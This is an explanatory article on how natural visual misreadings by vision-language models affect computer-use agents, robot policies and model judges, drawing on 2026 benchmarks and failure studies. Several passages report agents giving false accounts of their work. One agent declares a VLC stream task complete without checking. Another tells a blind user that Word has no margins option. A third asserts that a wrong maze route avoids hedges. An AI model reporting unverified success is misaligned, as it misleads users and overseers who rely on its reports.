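# How visual errors of vision-language models affect computer-use agents, robots and image judges

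## How does a visual mistake become an action?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers first used VLMs to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and now also use them to operate computers, steer robot arms and grade the work of other models. In each of these uses, the model sometimes makes a natural visual failure, meaning that it misreads an ordinary, unmanipulated image that people read correctly. When VLMs only answered questions, a misreading produced a wrong sentence, which the reader could check against the picture. Now a misreading can lead to a click, a movement or a grade, often with nobody watching.

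### One step of each system

A computer-use agent operates software in a loop, reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes this loop in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs a full desktop inside a virtual machine. The agent receives a screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree (a structured text description of a page or window, provided by the software), and returns a mouse movement, click, scroll or key press. The screen then changes, and the agent receives a new screenshot. Suppose a form has a box for "send me a paper copy" that is already ticked, but the agent reads it as empty. The agent clicks to tick the box, and the click lands where it aimed but unticks the box, because the agent misread the screen.

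A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built on a VLM. At each step, it takes the current camera frames and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs a short movement of the arm and gripper. If the model locates the cup two centimetres nearer than it is, the gripper misses the cup or knocks it over.

A model-based judge is a VLM that scores, compares or accepts the output or recorded behaviour of another system. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade image generators that had to draw the solution to a puzzle, such as by tracing a route through a maze. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, received the puzzle, a solution marked by a person and the generator's attempt, and returned a yes or a no. It agreed with human graders on 269 of 280 attempts. High agreement was easier to reach here because the judge had the right answer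 beside the attempt and most attempts were wrong. A judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with people most of the time. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge makes a false acceptance, meaning that it approves a wrong output or a failed task.

The three systems differ in what happens after the mistake. An agent that unticks the wrong box gets a new screenshot a moment later and may still correct the error. A robot also gets a new frame, but by then a cup may already be on the floor. A judge usually gets no feedback. Its verdict goes into a table of scores or a decision to proceed, without the image that would reveal the error.

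### From pixels to tokens

A VLM has a vision encoder, a language model, and usually a small connecting layer between them. The encoder can be far smaller than the language model. *Kimi K2.5*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters in total, of which 400 million are in the encoder, according to its model card.

The encoder typically cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then mixes information between patches, so that the numbers for a patch containing half a letter also reflect the rest of the word. Many designs then merge neighbouring patches to save computation. The result is a sequence of visual tokens, which the connecting layer converts into the format the language model uses for text. The language model processes the image and text tokens together and generates its answer one token at a time.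 For an agent, that answer may be an instruction to click at a pair of coordinates.

A small detail in a screenshot may fill only a fraction of one token's area. If a model uses patches 16 pixels on a side and merges them in blocks of four, each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes about 2,025 tokens. A checkbox 16 pixels wide fills a quarter of one token's square. If the software first halves the screenshot's width and height, to save money or because the provider caps image size, the checkbox fills a sixteenth, and the tick inside it is a few greyish pixels.

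Detail can also survive the encoder and be lost later. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models encode the image once, as a fixed sequence of tokens, whereas people keep looking back at the picture as the question becomes clearer. The model can shift its attention among those tokens, but it cannot recover a tick that the first pass blurred away unless the system gives it a tool for cropping and enlarging the original. Chen and colleagues suspect a further loss inside the language model, which they think reduces shapes to something close to verbal description. When one of their puzzles asked for the piece that fits a gap, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reasoned about "shoulders" and "necks" and chose the wrong outline. They based this hypothesis on reading failed answers and did not measure the compression inside the model.

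### Not registered, not used, not known

An agent might keep clicking a "Submit" button that is grey because a required field is empty. Three different failures could produce the same repeated click in the log. The agent may not have registered that the button is grey. It may have registered the colour, and would report it if asked, but not used it when choosing an action. Or it may not know that grey means disabled.

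*BabyVision* includes a clear example of a model missing a visual detail. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The model must follow the lines to match each object to its bin, and knowledge of the world doesn't help. Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched lines at a crossing and so swapped the bins for the cup and the core.

Distinguishing unused information from missing knowledge takes an experiment. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, using four open-weight VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters and about 7,000 pairs of a photograph and a factual question. They first removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image. Then they tested recognition by requiring the model to accept the correct name for the pictured subject and reject three false ones. If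 it passed but got the factual question wrong, they asked again with the name supplied, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" A model that then answered correctly had recognised the actor and had the date but had not connected them, while one that failed again lacked the fact, as far as this test can tell. In another example, a model confirms that a photograph shows a Pale Tussock Moth but answers that the insect is native to North America, when it comes from Europe and Asia. If it gave the same answer after being told the moth's name, the test would indicate missing knowledge.

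| Outcome (range over the four models) | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not recognise the thing | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognises it, answers correctly only once the name is given | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognises it, fails even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Missing knowledge is the most common cause of error, but these questions demand knowledge and the models tested are fairly small. Using a settings menu requires much less knowledge, so the middle row matters more for agents and robots. In at least one question in eight, the model recognised the picture and had the relevant fact stored but still answered incorrectly. A sharper image would not have fixed these errors. Earlier studies cited by Vo and colleagues attribute them to the model recognising the picture so late in its layers that it no longer retrieves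 the stored fact.

The top row can include errors with different causes. One model mistook a photograph of the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for one of the Forbidden City in Beijing. It may have missed the details that distinguish the two, or it may never have learned what the Mukden Palace looks like, and the yes-or-no check does not show which. Vo and colleagues therefore call their labels operational diagnostics and make no claim about causes. They also trained small classifiers to predict the outcome from the models' internal states before any answer appeared. At separating an unused fact from a missing one, the best classifier averaged 53.5, where random guessing scores 49.8.

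The distinction is still useful because each fault needs a different repair. If the model did not register a detail, it needs a better image or a closer crop. If it registered the detail but did not use it, it needs a prompt that makes it name what it has recognised. If it lacks knowledge, it needs to be given the missing fact. When Vo and colleagues matched the repair to the predicted fault, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, though the help came from GPT-5, a much stronger model.

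All of these are natural failures. Their rate depends on how often a model encounters hard views, such as half-hidden objects, odd angles, cropped windows and low resolution. In an attack, someone alters pixels or plants text in an image until the model produces the output they want, and the success rate depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Vo and colleagues did include some images that they had degraded with blur, noise and compression until recognition failed. These images weren't designed to produce a particular wrong answer, but they didn't come from ordinary use either, and the team treats that part of the study as a stress test.

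### How well frontier models see

*BabyVision*, published by Chen and colleagues in January 2026, contains 388 visual questions modelled on children's textbooks and developmental tests, such as finding the odd one out, following a line or counting blocks. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Later scores are not all directly comparable, because some models could run code. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K2.6* gives 39.8% for the model alone and 68.5% when it can write and run Python on the image. Alibaba Cloud states that its own model's score was obtained with a code interpreter.

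ActiveVision, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, is much harder. Its 85 items cover 17 kinds of task, such as counting closed loops in a tangle of rope or counting how many paired outlines differ in shape. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1% at about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% without the image, and the same with the image when its reasoning was switched off. Raising its reasoning effort to the maximum increased the score to 10.6% and the cost per item nearly a hundredfold. With only 85 items, the ranking of the models is mostly noise (nine correct answers against three), but the gap between the models and people is too large to be explained that way.

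The wrong answers follow patterns. Models undercount, and the shortfall grows as the scene gets more crowded. When they trace a path, they usually lose it within the first one or two moves. When they compare two panels, they tend to answer that nothing differs. On the tasks that ask which parts differ, GPT-5.5 at its three highest effort settings missed every real difference and never reported one that wasn't there. A judge with this tendency could miss changes when it compares a screen before and after a task.

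*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tests the inferences that people draw from a scene without effort, such as whether a car can fit between two parked ones or why a man stopped running after a bus. The benchmark has 522 tasks, 288 on still images and 234 on video. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, against 93.1% for people, and fell to 6.6% when the images and videos were removed. Its score on the video tasks rose by 17.9 points when it received 500 frames instead of 10, so some apparent failures of inference are due to missing visual information.

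The team excluded any task that a high-resolution crop would settle, which should have removed tasks that test only eyesight. Yet when they sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, 53% were errors of perception (the wrong object, facing direction or size), 41% were errors in inferring something not shown, and only 5% were errors of reasoning. The inference category includes missed visual cues, which made up 21% of all failures. Counting those as visual errors raises the visual share to about three quarters. Different models also tended to fail the same task for the same reason, which matters when one model is used to check another.

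These scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built images that no short description can capture. Guo and colleagues kept 522 of 3,466 draft tasks after three rounds of review in which every reviewer had to agree on the answer, a selection process that also raises the human score. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 2 of the 85 ActiveVision items, but it completes 83.5% of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators. Using most screens doesn't require visual tasks like counting loops of rope. The hard tests show that even the strongest models have this weakness, and roughly what kind of picture exposes it.

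### Small errors over many steps

Even a small error rate per screen can ruin a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. At 99% reliability per step, 74% of 30-step runs would contain no error, but only 4% of 318-step runs would. An agent would need about 99.8% reliability per step to complete half of the 318-step runs without an error, and 99.9% to complete 73% of them.

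The calculation relies on assumptions that do not hold in real tasks. Many tool calls do not depend on reading an image, and many errors are harmless. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because visual errors cluster. An agent that cannot read one application's icons will misread them on every visit, but may make no errors in another application. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but about 50% of the 318-step runs are now free of errors, compared with 4% when the risk is spread evenly.

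The formula also assumes that no error ever gets repaired. Let the agent notice and undo a share *r* of its mistakes before they do damage. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* at 99%, catching half of the errors raises the share of runs that end without a lasting error from 4% to 20%, and catching nine in ten raises it to 73%, exactly as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes. (Repairs cost extra steps, which this ignores, and some actions, such as sending an email, have no undo.)

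Agents currently do little to detect and repair their own errors. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they spent under 7% of their budget on this, though that figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. More effort might not help much with visual errors, because the agent has to check its work with the same vision that produced the error. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they let coding agents write their own image-analysis programs for ActiveVision. Accuracy rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but in one maze the program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing, stated that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted it.

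## How often do computer-use agents fail because they misread the screen?

Computer-use agents now complete most short desktop tasks but few long ones. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. People had scored about 72% on the original. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent at the benchmark's release in June 2026 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks. With partial credit it scored 54.8%, so its failed runs earned roughly 43% of the available credit on average.

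Neither score shows why a task failed. The agent may have misread the screen, forgotten an instruction or run into a frozen program. A completed task may also include a misreading that didn't affect the result. To find out how often vision is to blame, someone has to review the recorded runs and assign causes. Several groups published such counts in 2026, and the share of failures they linked to the screen ranged from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Much of that range comes from differences in how they counted.

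### Four kinds of failure

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted failures by the stage at which the agent went wrong:

- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished. In one run it should have been working on the second page of a document but clicked the thumbnail of the third.
- **Visual state misunderstanding:** the agent misreads what is visible. It entered a formula in the "Total Hours" column of a spreadsheet when the task called for "Total Earned".
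- **Hidden operation blindness:** the command the agent needs stays out of sight until it opens a menu or presses a shortcut. Trying to create a folder, an agent pressed a key combination that only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.
- **Grounding error:** the agent chooses the right target but the click lands beside it, for example just off a menu item.

Visual state misunderstanding most closely matches a natural visual failure. Grounding errors are also partly visual, since a model that locates a menu item slightly too high will miss it when clicking.

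Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 316 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. OpenAI's Codex then labeled the runs from their records. The team also tested whether the agent did better with a visual memory, a set of pictures from earlier successful runs that it could consult before acting.

| GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld (% of all tasks) | No memory | Full screenshots | Cropped screenshots | Complete memory system |
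| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 18.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1 | 78.8 | 60.3 | 52.5 |
| Grounding error | 27.5 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 22.5 |

The 73.1% is a share of all tasks attempted, as the instructions to Codex specified, so it means 231 of 316 tasks. The agent failed about 260 tasks, so close to nine in ten of its failures carried the label. But Codex could attach several labels to one task, and the average failed task carried about three of the four. The label therefore means that Codex found a misreading somewhere in the run, not that the misreading caused the task to fail. Choi and colleagues report no comparison of these labels with human ones, and models that judge recordings of agents also make mistakes.

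The team calls hidden operation blindness the dominant failure mode on OSWorld, at 67.1%, although its figures for cognitive failure and visual state misunderstanding are higher. The team may mean that hidden operations set OSWorld apart from WebForge, the team's web benchmark, where only 8% of tasks were labeled with hidden operation blindness. On a third benchmark, AgentNetBench, visual state misunderstanding is the most common failure, at 45.1%. That figure counts single actions, each compared with a known correct one, so it can't be compared with the 73.1% on OSWorld, where a run of up to 50 steps gets the label if the agent misreads just one screen.

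The memory experiment comes closer to testing what causes misreading. Giving the agent full screenshots from earlier runs barely reduced misreading and made two other problems worse. Choi and colleagues think the extra images helped the agent orient itself but added irrelevant detail. Cropping the images to the region that had changed left misreading at 68.3%. It fell to 32.3% only with the complete system, which also limits the search to examples that fit the current subtask. In that system, a model also checks each proposed action and blocks it if the agent seems to have gone off track. The team credits the narrower search, but no row in the table separates its effect from that of the checks, which may also have helped.

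With the complete system, the number of tasks labelled as misread fell by 129, but the number solved rose by only about 28. If the labels are right, most of the runs that no longer contained a misreading still failed because of some other fault. This agent is weak, however. An agent that solves 85% of such tasks has presumably stopped making many of these mistakes, and there is no reason to expect its remaining mistakes to be of the same kinds in the same proportions.

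### Other ways of dividing the blame

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, based on human labels on everyday tasks. Eight blind people used an agent built on GPT-5 on their own computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in Word, Excel and ten other desktop applications, and it fully carried out 52.5% of them. Four annotators found grounding errors in 24.6% of the 597 unsuccessful attempts and failures to find a hidden path in 21.4%.

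"Grounding error" has a wider meaning here than in Choi and colleagues' study. It covers missed clicks as well as controls that the agent invented or expected in the wrong place, as when it looked for Word's "Protect Document" command under the Home tab instead of Review. That mistake may come more from misremembering Word's layout than from misreading the screen, so the 24.6% includes errors that aren't visual. The agent also received an accessibility tree with each screenshot, which would have spared it from reading some of the small print. The participants gave up on some kinds of task after repeated failures, which kept some hard cases out of the sample.

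In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that work through the screen with agents that work through typed commands on the same 440 desktop tasks. They sampled 80 failures from the best agent of each type and gave each failure one primary label. For the best screen agent, GPT-5.4, they attributed 61.3% of failures to executing the workflow (steps out of order, missing confirmations, stopping early) and 38.7% to finding the right menu or control. They had no separate category for misreading the screen, so misreadings are counted under those two.

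The command-line agents don't have to look at the screen. The best of them, running GPT-5.5, passed 48.2% of the tasks, against 59.1% for GPT-5.4 on the screen. The command-line agent failed mostly because commands were missing or didn't work as documented, and it passed 69.3% after the team repaired them. This ten-point lead doesn't measure how much misreading the screen lowers an agent's score, because the repair used the requirements of the tests themselves and the two agents ran on different models.

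In a smaller but more informative experiment from the same study, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the procedure, including which menu to open, what to type and when to save. GPT-5.4's pass rate went from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more task, though it worked about a fifth faster. The pass rate should have risen much more if the agent had been failing because it didn't know the steps. Even when given the steps, it had to find each control, keep track of what had changed and get through a long sequence of actions. It seems likely that a good part of what the study labels "workflow execution" begins with a misread screen, but the experiment can't show how much.

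Sometimes the model reads its input correctly, but the input is wrong. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the programs between a model and the interface that take screenshots, carry out clicks and report the results. They confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications and traced 88 (26.3%) to the observation stage, where the evidence passed to the agent did not match the live interface.

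Someone reading an agent's log could easily mistake some failures for visual errors, even though a model that read the screen perfectly would have failed in the same way. One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, always tells its model that the screen measures 1920 by 1080 pixels. On a 2560 by 1440 display, a model that relied on those dimensions to click the centre of the screen would click 320 pixels too far left and 180 pixels too high. Another agent, UI-TARS-desktop, typed a WhatsApp message and clicked where it saw the send button, but the message wasn't sent because the agent's own transparent status window lay on top and received the click.

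Not all of the 88 defects concern what was on the screen. By the study's counts per application, about 35 fall into a group that includes programs accepting a task as finished without evidence. The 335 defects are also not a sample of what users run into, because Shao and colleagues confirmed 99 defects from bug reports and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes. A defect that many developers share therefore counts many times. The 26.3% shows where this kind of software is badly built, but it is weak evidence of how often a given agent fails.

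None of these counts isolates the failures that a correct reading of the screen would have prevented. Measuring those would require rerunning failed tasks with the misread detail supplied in words, much as Vo and colleagues gave a model the name of the person in a photograph.

### Reading a change

An agent also has to compare each screenshot with the next to tell whether an action worked. Pillai and colleagues tested this ability on its own. They recorded people doing office tasks on Linux machines and built two tests from the recordings.

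In the first task, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and must put them in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model must exclude it without being warned that this might happen. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did best of eight models, correctly ordering 65.1% of the sets without a stray screenshot. Its reported score on OSWorld is 83%.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at spotting the intruder, the screenshot from another job, than at telling which of the other two came first. In its best setting, it picked out 97.1% of intruders but got the full answer right, including the order of the other two screenshots, in only 51.4% of cases. When it found the intruder, it therefore ordered the remaining pair correctly about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Two weaker models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, often repeated the order in which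 they had received the images, which accounts for 38% to 46% of their wrong answers.

In the second test, a model sees the screen just before and just after a single action and must identify the action. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an F1 score of 0.96 on clicks (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1), 0.75 on drags and 0.66 on keyboard commands. It named the exact keys in only 46.4% of the keyboard cases. Keyboard commands can change very little on the screen. For example, saving a file may change a single character in the title bar, and an agent that misses this change cannot tell whether the document has been saved.

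These tests require more than an agent usually needs, since a working agent has a record of its recent actions and the order of its screenshots. But they show how little the models get from the images alone, which matters when that record is missing or misleading. For example, a program can respond late, so that the next screenshot still shows the old state.

A model can also see the right evidence but not use it properly without instructions. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs containing several cars. A good answer would list the cars or ask which one was meant. Without further instructions, the models committed to a single answer in at least 95.8% of 457 such cases. When the prompt told them to list the candidates first, the rate ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for Mistral Small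 3.2. (The abstract gives "exceeding 95%" for models that had listed the candidates correctly, but that matches the results without the listing step.) Marking the candidates on the image hardly helped four of the five models. Adding explicit instructions to inspect the image, judge whether the question had one answer and only then decide how to respond brought the rate down to between 8.5% and 12% for all five.

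The team's benchmark, VPAC-Bench, applies this idea to activities in progress. The model sees a photograph and must identify what stage an activity has reached, such as whether a tool has touched the object yet or whether the job is done. On physical changes of state, the five models averaged 26.7%. They averaged 80% when the prompt told them which two stages to distinguish and what evidence to look for, although part of the gain came from having fewer answers to choose from. In a comparison using three of the models, accuracy was 86.1% with this help and 47.8% when the model had to work out for itself which distinction mattered. An agent that has just clicked a button must also work this out for itself, because nobody tells it which part of the screen would prove that the click worked.

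Dai and colleagues tested models on photographs, not screens, so their rates do not apply directly to computer-use agents. But one of their five models was GPT-5.4-mini, which Choi and colleagues' agent also uses. After listing the candidates, it still committed to a single answer in 54.7% of cases. When that model clicks the wrong one of two similar buttons, a judge reading the log may record a misread screen even though the model had detected both buttons.

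### From a missed button to a claim of success

Choi and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to play an online video stream in the VLC media player. It found the right menu, opened the dialog for network streams and entered the address, but then missed the Play button. The dialog closed without starting the video, and the agent assumed the task was complete. The dialog closes in much the same way whether or not the stream has started, so the agent needs to check whether the player behind it is showing anything.

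Each of the studies would classify this run differently. Under Choi and colleagues' scheme, the missed button is a grounding error and the belief that the task was complete is a cognitive failure. If the agent also mistook the idle player for a playing one, that is a visual state misunderstanding, and the run counts toward three of the four totals. Zhou and colleagues allow one label per run and count a failure of self-checking as part of the problem it occurs with, so they would probably have labelled this one workflow execution. In Kodandaram and colleagues' scheme, it could count as both a grounding error and a failure to recognise when to stop. Shao and colleagues would include it only if the surrounding software had contributed, for instance by reporting the click as successful.

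The software around the model often contributes to failures. When the agent framework cua sends a keystroke, it reports success before the operating system has finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot still shows the old state. The browser agent Skyvern marks an action as completed as soon as it issues the command, without checking the page again. In 119 of the 335 failures that Shao and colleagues confirmed, the program did the wrong thing without crashing or showing an error message.

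In the VLC run, the checking model in Choi and colleagues' complete system detected that something had gone wrong, and the agent reopened the dialog with a keyboard shortcut and finished the job. Without such a check, the user receives the false report. When one of Kodandaram and colleagues' participants asked for custom margins in Word, the agent failed to find the setting and wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A sighted user could have checked by opening the Margins menu, but a blind user would have had to go through the menus with a screen reader, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

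## How precisely can agents point at what they see?

An agent that has read the screen correctly still has to tell the software where to click. This step, called GUI grounding, turns a description of a screen element, such as "the Save icon in the toolbar", into click coordinates. A click can miss for reasons other than a visual error by the model.

### From the screen to the model and back

The agent's software takes a screenshot and usually shrinks it to fit the provider's size limit. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives a limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total for the Claude 4.6 models. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 3.75 million. The model then outputs a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Many models give these in pixels of the image they received, while others use a scale from 0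 to 1000 in each direction. The software converts the coordinates into a position on the real screen and clicks there.

Suppose the screen measures 3840 by 2160 pixels and the software shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720, a third of its width and height. An icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide. If the model names a point 5 pixels to the right of the icon's centre in the smaller image, the software multiplies the coordinates by three and clicks 15 pixels from the centre. The click misses, because the icon extends only 12 pixels to each side. A click with the same error would still land on a button 200 pixels wide.

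Such reductions are routine. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shrinks a screenshot from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887. Anthropic offers no setting to change this and advises users to enlarge small text and controls in the application.

A click can also miss because the model and the software use different coordinate frames, as can happen with Clevrr-Computer's fixed screen size. For example, if the software sends a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to a Claude 4.6 model, the image exceeds the size limit, and Anthropic's service shrinks it to about 1430 by 804 without reporting the change. A button 1,600 pixels from the left edge of the screen is then 1,192 pixels from the left edge of the smaller image. If the model returns 1,192 and the software clicks there, the click lands about 400 pixels to the left of the button. Anthropic calls this kind of mismatch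 the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

The two faults produce different patterns of missed clicks. A wrong convention makes clicks miss in a regular way. In this example, the error grows with distance from the left edge, from about 100 pixels for a button at 400 to about 400 pixels for one at 1,600. Poor sight scatters clicks around the target, which matters most when the target is small. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice uses similar signs. It suggests checking the declared image size if clicks are always off in one direction, and suspecting a tiny target or lost detail if they land close but miss. A line of arithmetic fixes a wrong convention, but poor sight requires a better image or a better model.

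### Cells, icons and the gaps between letters

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) separates the two faults using 1,500 screenshots, each with an instruction that needs only one answer. It has three subsets of 500. Sheets covers spreadsheet cells, borders and resize handles; Text covers words, characters and cursor positions in documents; and Pro covers controls in 100 mock-ups of professional applications. A click counts if it falls inside the target. Some text tasks require a box that covers at least 90% of a passage and contains little else.

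Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2% over the three subsets, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%. The averages hide large differences between targets.

| Success rate (%) | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sheets, all targets** | 97.6 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Cell | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Border or resize handle | 91.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| **Pro, all targets** | 82.4 | 81.2 | 82.0 |
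| Text element | 92.9 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| Icon | 71.1 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| **Text, all targets** | 69.6 | 63.2 | 53.4 |
| Word | 90.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
| Single character | 70.4 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Cursor position | 64.7 | 62.6 | 51.9 |
| Box around a passage | 56.0 | 50.7 | 30.6 |

The best models almost never miss a spreadsheet cell, but when the cursor had to go directly before, after or between words, no frontier model got more than half the positions right. An agent that has to add a missing word to a contract therefore has a fair chance of putting it in the wrong place.

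Size explains part of this. The typical Text target covers about 0.03% of the screen, roughly 15 by 15 pixels, and is 7.5 times smaller than the typical Sheets target. But across models and subsets, accuracy was only 10.7 points higher on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest quarter. Icons aren't especially small, yet they make up 38% of the items on Pro and 57% of the leading models' failures. To find the right icon, a model has to know which symbol stands for the action, so some of these errors come from missing knowledge. When Sacco and colleagues switched on reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, its score on the same images rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, so lost detail can't account for all of its misses.

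Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max were at the bottom of the ranking, with 3.1% and 2.8%. The prompt had told every model to answer in pixels of the 1024 by 768 screenshot, but these two mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000. A button at (900, 600) becomes (879, 781) on that scale, so the click lands below the bottom of the screen. When the team converted the answers to pixels, Gemini rose to 78.1%, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen to 55.4%. Gemini therefore lost about 75 points by using the wrong scale and 22 by pointing at the wrong place. Qwen lost about 53 and 45, so its pointing is also weak. Several other models near the bottom may have used the wrong scale too, but the team reports conversions for only three models. One of the low scorers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 0.2%, which is worse than always clicking the centre of the screen.

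An agent that doesn't follow the requested format would still click in the wrong places. But this failure is very weak evidence about its vision, so the converted scores are better for comparing how well models see. The benchmark also doesn't test the scaling problem, because every screenshot is 1024 by 768 and reached the models at that size. Targets on a 4K desktop would be much smaller if the screenshot were shrunk to that size.

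### Covered buttons, look-alikes and drags

Real desktops are often messier than PointerBench's screens. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), Zhao, Chen and Wang simulated messy desktops by pasting real screenshots of application windows onto a Windows background, which let them vary one complication at a time. They tested five open models from 2024 and 2025, all much weaker than current frontier models.

Clutter had surprisingly little effect on the three best models, whose accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% with up to 12 windows on the screen. But their accuracy fell from above 75% to below 20% when another window left only 30% to 50% of the target visible. In one case, the "Paste" entry in a menu was half hidden but still legible, and the model instead clicked a similar-looking icon that was fully visible. Look-alike elements alone barely affected accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues had placed them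 in windows behind the target, which made them easier to dismiss.

The nuisances did more harm together. InfiGUI-G1, one of the best models, hit more than 80% of targets on a single window but 61.6% on what the team calls a common desktop, with four to six windows, some look-alikes and 10% to 20% of the target hidden. At the next two difficulty levels, it hit 44.9% and 21.4%. Scores at the hardest level, around 10%, are less reliable because only about 80% of the marked target positions there were accurate and 15% of the items had more than one valid answer. The test also doesn't let an agent bring the covered window to the front before clicking, which a working agent could do if it noticed the need.

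Many computer tasks take more than a click. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues wrote 206 tasks for CUActSpot, the benchmark in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026), including dragging a video's progress bar to a given time and tracing an object's outline to cut it out of a photograph. To pass a task, a model must place every required point in the right region, and in the right order where order matters. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall, at 63.6%. It scored 87.5% on tables, 73.7% on ordinary controls, 65.6% on drawn shapes, 47.6% on photographs and 43.8% on text. Tables were easy and text was hard on this benchmark too, even though different people built the two benchmarks in different ways.

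The CUActSpot paper also measured how much pointing affects task completion. GPT-5.4 planned every step of OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 30 actions, and one of four models supplied the coordinates. The table compares the results with each model's scores on CUActSpot and on ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used test of single clicks in high-resolution professional software.

| Model supplying the coordinates | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | CUActSpot (%) | OSWorld tasks completed (%) |
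| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1 | 15.4 | 37.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8 | 15.3 | 38.2 |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 63.6 | 44.1 |

The two models that were best at single clicks completed the fewest tasks. Four models are too few to prove much, and Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-Ground-Any themselves. Still, a high ScreenSpot-Pro score doesn't guarantee a better agent. Better pointing also brought modest gains in this setup. GPT-5.4 scored four times as high as GUI-Owl on CUActSpot, but its task completion rate was only 6.4 percentage points higher.

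### Zooming in

The most direct remedy is to show the model less of the screen at a larger size. For the 24-pixel icon, the software could crop a region of 1280 by 720 pixels from the original screenshot and send it at full resolution. The icon stays 24 pixels wide, and an error of 5 pixels in the model's answer is still 5 pixels on the real screen, so the click hits. The software only has to add the position of the region's top-left corner to the model's answer to get the screen coordinates.

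In *GUI-Lens* (2026), up to two such crops raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on 300 ScreenSpot-Pro items by 10.3 points and increased the running time to 1.27 times the original. *UI-Zoomer* (2026), which zooms in only when a predicted click seems uncertain, reports the largest gains on high-resolution screens, where icons gained more than text. Its gains were smallest on ScreenSpot-v2, a test with ordinary phone and web screens.

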